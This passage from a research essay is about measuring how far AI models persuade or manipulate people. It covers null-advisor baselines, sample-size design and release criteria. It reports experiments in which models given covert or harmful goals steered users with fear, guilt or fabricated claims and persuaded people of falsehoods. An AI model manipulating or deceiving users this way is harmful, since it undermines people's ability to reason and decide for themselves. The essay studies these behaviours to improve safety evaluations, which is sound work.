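The paper reports that participants in the harmful conditions had twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01), but it doesn't identify the comparison group. If that group talked to the balanced assistant, the figure measures the effect of harmful steering. If it talked to an assistant with a beneficial incentive, the figure measures the difference between steering in opposite directions, much like pass-through, and would be larger. The dataset is public, so other researchers could calculate both effects.

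### Evidence from the messages themselves

Researchers can also check the model's messages for bad persuasion. If a model mostly uses accurate facts and relevant arguments, this is some evidence that people had good reasons to change their minds, but if it mostly uses guilt and fear, their reasons were probably worse.

#### Manipulative cues

In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check responses for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a covert goal. Yet the two versions had almost the same effect on policy beliefs, strengthening 56% and 55% and flipping 49% and 46%, respectively.

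The margins of error on these differences are about 5 and 6 percentage points, so the extra cues could have had a modest effect in either direction. Still, tripling the manipulative language clearly didn't triple the influence. Most of the model's advantage over the cards must have come from something else, possibly good arguments, trust in the AI or subtler tactics outside the eight categories.

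Identifying the cues was also difficult. The language model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include hard cases. In finance, the version told to manipulate people strengthened more beliefs than the other version (49% against 42%), but the researchers didn't count cues there because they had checked their method only on policy conversations.

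Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to persuade people less. The model may have used these appeals when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that they backfire.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* also found little connection between manipulative language and changes in belief. It tested nine measures from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how much people's beliefs changed (a correlation of 0.14). But the paper compared the measures with absolute change, much of which may be random fluctuation that no detector could predict, so the true connection could be stronger.

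#### Facts and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight prompts. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. People would be right to change their minds this way if the evidence was good.

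With the fact-based prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. This instruction didn't detectably change how persuasive the model was, but the test is weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

A long list of facts might also persuade people by making the AI look like an expert, even if they don't weigh the facts. Testing this would require a group that heard equally impressive but irrelevant facts.

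The advantage of fact-based prompts also varies between models. Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the same prompt in their first experiment. With GPT-4.1, the prompt reduced the average effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

### Simulated people and developers' own tests

Testing persuasion on people is slow and expensive, so some evaluators use language models as participants instead. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used both people and models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), models posed as helpful assistants and tried to steer people towards a chosen position on controversial topics. A conversation counted as a success if the person's opinion moved in that direction at all. Success rates ranged from 41.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 63.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

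This measure compares people only with their own first answers. If a model had no influence, a fifth of people gave the same answer twice, and the rest were equally likely to drift up or down, the model would "succeed" with 40% of people, about as often as the least persuasive model did. That model's average shift was above zero, which suggests some real influence, but the success rate doesn't measure how much. The gap between the two models is more informative, provided that similar people talked to each.

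The 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models by having them persuade another language model. Each reversed the target's attitude in at least 82% of attempts, and two did so in 98.8%. The newer models may be more persuasive, but the simulated target was probably also easier to persuade. Liu and colleagues say that language models have a bias towards compliance. The score depends on the target as well as the persuader. When Liu and colleagues trained one target model to resist, its average opinion shift fell from 3.56 to 1.34.

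Simulated participants can also change the persuader's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with a language model, the share of responses with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the persuader told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the persuader not told to.

Models are also poor at predicting how much a real person's rating will change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave four models the transcript of each conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of about 15.7 points, the average absolute change. Two of the four models did slightly worse than that, although all four could tell to some extent whose ratings would change more.

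Google is the clearest example here of a developer testing a frontier model's persuasiveness on people and publishing the results. It used Akbulut and colleagues' methods to produce the findings on harmful manipulation in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, the document released with the model, and in its safety framework report on the model. Akbulut and colleagues also cite public documents in which Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to manipulation or related ideas. These references don't establish whether the companies test each new model on people or what baselines they use.

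Outside researchers supply much of the other evidence. Several researchers on the 19-model study work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Chen and colleagues are at Yale University. Outsiders can test several companies' models against the same baseline, so the results are easier to compare, but they usually have to wait until a model is released publicly.

### The baselines side by side

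An unrelated chat doesn't count as a null advisor in this table, because it makes no recommendation on the question that participants answer.

| Evaluation | Baseline | What it removes | What stays mixed | Null advisor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Non-political chat, or sometimes a non-political message | Ordinary fluctuation and most general effects of chatting | Reasons, deference and wanting to please the researcher | No |
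| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200-word persuasive message | The effect of a short written case | Replies, rapport and extra material | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Unrelated video or blank page | Ordinary fluctuation | Everything about the conversation, including reasons and deference | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Human campaign advertisement | The persuasion that a campaign could already achieve | Source, format, length and quality of argument | No |
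| Akbulut and colleagues | Six one-sided cards | Ordinary fluctuation and the effect of reading a one-sided case | New arguments, conversation, manipulation and trust in the AI | No |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Balanced assistant, but no published comparison of average change | Potentially, the effect of discussing the topic with an AI | One-sided reasons, emotional pressure and deference | No |
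| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) | Each person's first answer | Differences in where people started | Ordinary fluctuation and every kind of influence | No |
| Liu and colleagues | The simulated target's first answer | Differences in where the target started | The persuader's skill and the target's compliance | No |

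## Deciding whether to add null advisors to model evaluations

Null advisors would help explain why people change their answers in a persuasion evaluation, but they make the study larger and don't alter how much the model influences people. For most evaluations, a reasonable compromise is to report total influence, use a coin flip to choose which side the model argues, and include a one-line recommendation as a baseline. A random advisor is mainly worth adding when the questions have known answers.

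### What evaluators would gain

Suppose models A and B each move people 10 points towards a side chosen by coin flip. A one-line recommendation for that side moves people 9 points when it appears under model A's name and 2 points under model B's. Model A's arguments and conversation add only 1 point, so its developer would achieve little by training it to argue less forcefully. Changing how model B argues could matter a great deal, because its arguments and conversation add 8 points. An evaluation that compared both models only with an unrelated chat would not reveal this difference.

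A common baseline would also make studies easier to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compared spoken conversations with the model to conversations with a human, and found the model had 65% of the human's effect on opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared written conversations to a non-political chat and reported effects in points. These results can't be put on one scale, but if both studies had included the same one-line recommendation, readers could compare each model's effect with the recommendation's.

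Even with a shared baseline, evaluations would need similar questions and participants to be comparable. Akbulut and colleagues measured 12 outcomes across policy, finance and health, and all 12 differed between at least two of the three countries studied. A shared baseline removes such differences only if they affect the baseline and the model equally.

The third benefit is that null advisors help evaluators choose a remedy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own training. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, and used it to select replies from open models. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. If a model persuades people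 mainly by making many claims, some of them false, checking those claims is a better safeguard than telling users they are talking to an AI.

If people follow whatever the AI recommends, checking its facts won't help much, because it may make a recommendation without stating any facts. Showing users how often the AI has been wrong is more promising. Jones and colleagues found that people relied less on an always-wrong advisor only when they learned the right answers.

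### Reasons not to add them

The main argument against null advisors is that harm depends on how much people's views or choices change, whatever the cause. A voter who believes a false statistic and a voter who trusts the AI blindly may cast the same vote. The European Union's AI Act also focuses on outcomes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it bans certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

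One reply is that manipulation can be wrong even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm", because the manipulator tries to get around a person's ability to reason. A more practical reply is that a good tutor changes many minds, so a limit on total influence alone would penalise a model for correcting people's mistakes.

Still, the objection is right that the total effect should come first. Model A moves people 10 points, but only 1 point more than a one-line recommendation does. Reporting only the 1 point could make a risky model look harmless, so evaluators should report both the total and the comparison with a null advisor.

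Extra groups also cost money and take time just before a release, when developers have little to spare. The cost of recruiting participants is modest. Jones and colleagues paid online participants $16.50 an hour, and at that rate adding 392 people to a 15-minute study would cost about $1,600 before platform fees. Recruitment can also be quick. Hackenburg and colleagues collected nearly 77,000 sets of answers in a little over five months, or about 480 a day including the gaps between studies.

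Writing the materials, getting ethical approval and analysing the results take longer, but an evaluator can do much of this work once and reuse it. The evaluator should still run the baseline groups again alongside each new model, because people's opinions of AI may change between releases.

Ethics boards may also refuse to let researchers present worthless advice as genuine. This is a good reason to avoid that design, but evaluators can still use a null advisor if they tell participants that a coin flip determined the advisor's side, or that some of the advice is random.

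#### Brief trials and daily use

A ten-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may not show how much an assistant influences someone who has used it every day for a year. The results from Jones and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because people trusted their AI advisor from the start. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had a track record. One later analysis suggested that a good record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%, but the planned test found no clear increase. All five conversations took place in one session, so the experiment can't show how months of use would change the advisor's influence.

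Evidence on how long the effects last is mixed. OpenAI reported an effect of 0.8% one week after spoken conversations about party preferences, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained after a month. The difference may be due to the questions, since a party preference is probably harder to shift than an opinion on a single policy.

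People act on AI advice outside political surveys. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports that people readily followed advice about their own problems, but that the advice improved their well-being no more than casual conversation did.

All of this limits measurements of total influence too, so it isn't a reason to leave out null advisors in particular. But the split between arguments and trust may carry over to everyday use less well than the total does. If people come to trust an assistant more as they use it, a brief trial will understate how much they defer to it. Evaluators could partly check this by recruiting regular users of the developer's existing models and reporting those users' results separately.

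### Questions without a right answer

Random advice is hard to define for opinions because nobody can say how often an advisor is right about a topic like immigration policy. Researchers can instead flip a coin to choose which side the advisor argues.

Suppose people's support for a policy averages 50 out of 100. After talking to a model that argues for the policy, one group averages 58. Another group, whose model argues against it, averages 44. The groups differ by 14 points, so the model moves people an average of 7 points towards the side it argues. As with pass-through, ordinary drift in the ratings cancels out.

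The midpoint between the groups is 51, which is 1 point above the starting average. The arguments for the policy may have been slightly better, or ratings may have risen anyway. To tell these apart, the researcher would need a group that had an unrelated conversation.

The 14-point gap measures how much people's opinions depend on which side someone else chose for the model. This is close to what matters if a political campaign or a government can make that choice. But a model whose side is chosen at random is not a null advisor, since its arguments may still be informative.

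A one-line recommendation comes closer to a null advisor. If participants know that the side was chosen by a coin flip, and the advisor gives no reasons, they learn nothing from the recommendation about which side is better. Any movement towards that side must come from deferring to the advisor, thinking more about the side it named, or wanting to please the researcher. As with other advice that people know is worthless, their response may understate how much they defer to an advisor they trust.

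Akbulut and colleagues assign the favoured side at random. They report how many people strengthened or reversed their beliefs, but don't compare average final ratings between the two sides. An evaluator with similar data could use that comparison to estimate the pull without recruiting more participants.

### A worked design

A fuller evaluation could compare four conditions: an unrelated conversation, a one-line assertion, fixed arguments and the live model. In the last three, a coin flip decides which side the advisor takes. People rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

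The evaluator also varies the source label on the fixed arguments and the live model. Half the participants see "an AI model" and the other half also see the developer's name. Both labels are true, so the evaluator doesn't have to present a machine as a person. This tests trust in the developer rather than trust in AI generally, but users will see the developer's name after release.

#### How many people?

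The number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the final ratings and d is the smallest difference the study should detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With a standard deviation of 25 and a difference of 5 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392 people per group, or 784 in all.

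An evaluator may also want to know whether the developer's name makes more difference in a live conversation than on a fixed text. This is an interaction, estimated by subtracting one difference from another. The estimate contains the random error of four averages instead of two, so the variance doubles. Detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 784 people in each of four groups, or 3,136 in all. Detecting one of 2.5 points takes four times as many, or 12,544.

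The table shows a version that can detect a 5-point interaction and a cheaper version that can't:

| Group | Label | With a 5-point interaction | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | Developer's name | 392 | 392 |
| One-line assertion | Developer's name | 392 | 392 |
| Fixed arguments | Developer's name | 784 | 196 |
| Fixed arguments | "An AI model" | 784 | 196 |
| Live model | Developer's name | 784 | 196 |
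| Live model | "An AI model" | 784 | 196 |
| Total | | 3,920 | 1,568 |

The cheaper version can still detect a 5-point difference between fixed arguments and the live model, averaged over the labels, or between the labels, averaged over the formats. But an interaction between format and label would have to be 10 points to have the same chance of detection. The assertion must be compared with a group that saw the same label, and only 196 people read fixed arguments under the developer's name. The smallest difference the cheaper version can reliably detect in that comparison is about 6 points.

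#### Ways to save

Comparing each of three kinds of advisor with its own control group would take 3 × 784 = 2,352 people, but sharing one control group reduces this to 4 × 392 = 1,568. An evaluator who cares only about comparisons with the control group should make that group larger than the others. With 536 people in the control group and 309 in each of the other three, the total falls to 1,463.

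If the shared control group happens to be unusual, it distorts every comparison in the same direction. Making several comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. A stricter test that accounts for three comparisons would raise the required sample size from 392 to about 523.

Adjusting for first answers saves even more. If the correlation between first and final ratings is r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r²:

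| Design | No adjustment | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 784 | 502 | 282 |
| Cheaper version | 1,568 | 1,004 | 564 |
| With a 5-point interaction | 3,920 | 2,509 | 1,411 |

A correlation of 0.6 between first and final ratings is plausible for everyday questions. If both ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that correlation implies a standard deviation of 25 × √(2 × 0.4) = 22.4 for changes in belief, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* reported about 22. Researchers who put the 22 into the sample-size formula shouldn't also multiply by 1 − r², because that would count the effect of the correlation twice.

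Some people will leave before the end. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assigning them to groups, so an evaluator who needs 392 people should start with about 406.

#### Measuring actions

An evaluation should measure at least one action, because ratings may be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that persuasive conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, compared with a neutral AI conversation. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. A developer who picks the model that changes ratings least might therefore not get the one that changes behaviour least.

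Yes-or-no actions can require larger samples. If 34% of a baseline group would sign a petition, detecting an increase to 44% takes about 370 people per group, which is feasible with the design above. Detecting an increase to 39% takes about 1,450 per group.

### What to keep on a small budget

An evaluator with very little money should use only the live model and randomize which side it argues for. If the model moves people 5 points toward whichever side it argues for, the two groups will end up 10 points apart. Detecting that gap takes 196 people (98 per side), compared with 784 for testing a live model against an unrelated chat. This design measures only the average effect across the two sides, so it can't show whether the model persuades people more easily of one side than the other.

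The effect will usually be smaller than in a study where the model always argues against the participant, because about half of these participants already agree with the model. In Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive conditions, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

The next group to add is the one-line assertion, which shows how far people move without any arguments. Comparing it with the live model takes 784 people. Adding a fixed-arguments group after that takes 392 more. An unrelated conversation helps with comparison to published studies and with checking whether the model's influence is stronger on one side. Most evaluators can leave out the interaction with the label unless their choice of safeguard depends on it.

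#### Questions with known answers

A random advisor is worth adding when the evaluation covers facts or reasoning, such as how two medicines interact or which loan costs less. The evaluator can then check whether people follow the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. The questions should be ones people would ask an AI, because an advisor's influence depends on how much people already know.

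Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the advisor's past record couldn't reveal whether its answer was right. In these conversations, language models persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when the models argued for the truth, and 71% when they argued for a falsehood. People therefore had only a little protection against false arguments.

An evaluator who wants to measure deference as well as accuracy should also include a group that knows the advice is random and sees no reasons for it.

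#### Hidden humans

A hidden human separates the effect of the model's messages from that of the label, and can also show whether people resist false arguments better when they come from a person than from a model. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. Arguing for the truth appeared to help GPT-5 less than it helped the humans (15 percentage points versus 32), but that difference could be due to chance.

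For a routine release, a human group is hard to justify. Comparing the new model with the previous one costs less and shows whether persuasion has increased, which is the more urgent question.

### Can simulated participants replace people?

Simulated participants would make extra groups almost free, but recent validation studies give good reasons not to rely on them.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models played each participant, using that person's first opinions, demographic details and personality scores.

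Five of the six models had no detectable bias in their average final opinions, but their average errors for individuals were between 0.64 and 0.82 steps on a five-step scale. The sixth model's average error was 0.90 steps. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but usually by less. When the models also had to guess people's first opinions, none reproduced their final opinions.

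The simulated participants also didn't find the same arguments convincing as the people they were playing. The correlation between the models' and the people's rankings of the comments was between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed with one another about the comments, so even a good simulator might have done poorly on this test. Still, an evaluator who wants to compare arguments with bare assertions needs participants who respond to arguments as people do.

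*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated participants with GPT-5 and with something very like a null advisor, which only repeated a sentence saying the claim was true or false. An ordinary simulated participant moved 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, the repeated sentence raised the participant's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 left it at 3%.

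Moore and colleagues also ranked five frontier models and the repeated sentence as persuaders. The repeated sentence came second of the six with the ordinary simulator, but last with a simulator they had built to track related beliefs and update them by explicit probability rules. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model just by changing the simulator.

Moore and colleagues didn't test the repeated sentence on real people. The moral-dilemma experiment described earlier found that people can also respond strongly to bare recommendations, so we can't be certain that the ordinary simulator was the wrong one. The new simulator scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for the ordinary simulator, but another language model assigned those scores. The new simulator's average error against real people's beliefs was barely smaller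 than the ordinary one's (0.143 compared with 0.145).

A simulator with a constant bias could still be useful, because the bias would cancel out when the evaluator subtracted one group's results from another's. The evidence that the bias is constant is mixed. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the models' predictions of belief change correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. For three of the four models, the size of the errors didn't detectably depend on the experimental condition. But Llama 3.1 70B predicted too much change when the assistant had a harmful incentive, so its bias wouldn't cancel in the comparison a safety evaluator wants to make.

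Simulated participants may also exaggerate how much people defer to advice. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which language models moved towards advice far more readily than people did and rarely kept their first answer. Evaluators therefore need human participants to estimate how much a model influences people.

### Results that should change a release decision

Before seeing the results, the developer should decide what size of effect would matter. Suppose it decides that a new model needs further safeguards if it pulls people at least 5 points further than the previous one. With 392 people per model and no adjustment for first answers, the margin of error is ±3.5 points. If the estimated increase is 2 points, the true change could be anything from −1.5 to 5.5 points. That range includes 5, so the developer should collect more data before concluding that the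 increase is acceptable.

If the total is large enough to matter, the baselines help with choosing a response. The figures below are invented and show the average pull towards a side chosen by coin flip:

| Assertion | Fixed arguments | Live model | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10 | People follow the recommendation itself | Stop the model from volunteering opinions on disputed questions, show users its error rate, and test again |
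| 2 | 9 | 10 | The arguments do most of the work | Check the facts, and delay release if many are false or the model leaves out the other side without being told to |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | The conversation does most of the work | Read transcripts for flattery and pressure, retrain the model if they are common, and test again |

Accurate arguments shouldn't be enough to clear a model with a large total effect. A company or government could instruct the model to give only the true facts that favour one side, and people would have no way of knowing what it had left out. The developer could still release the model but restrict such instructions and watch for accounts that use it for mass persuasion.

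For a model that will advise people about health or money, evaluators should give more weight to how often it persuades people of right versus wrong answers than to opinion ratings. If it persuades people of wrong answers almost as often as right ones, they can't protect themselves by judging its arguments, and the developer should delay that use until the model makes fewer mistakes or users can easily check its answers.

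Delaying a release protects people only if the same capability isn't available elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9 by selecting its most persuasive replies. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A new model that is no more persuasive than software anyone can already run adds little risk from deliberate propaganda. It may still add risk from misplaced trust, because far more people will ask it for advice.
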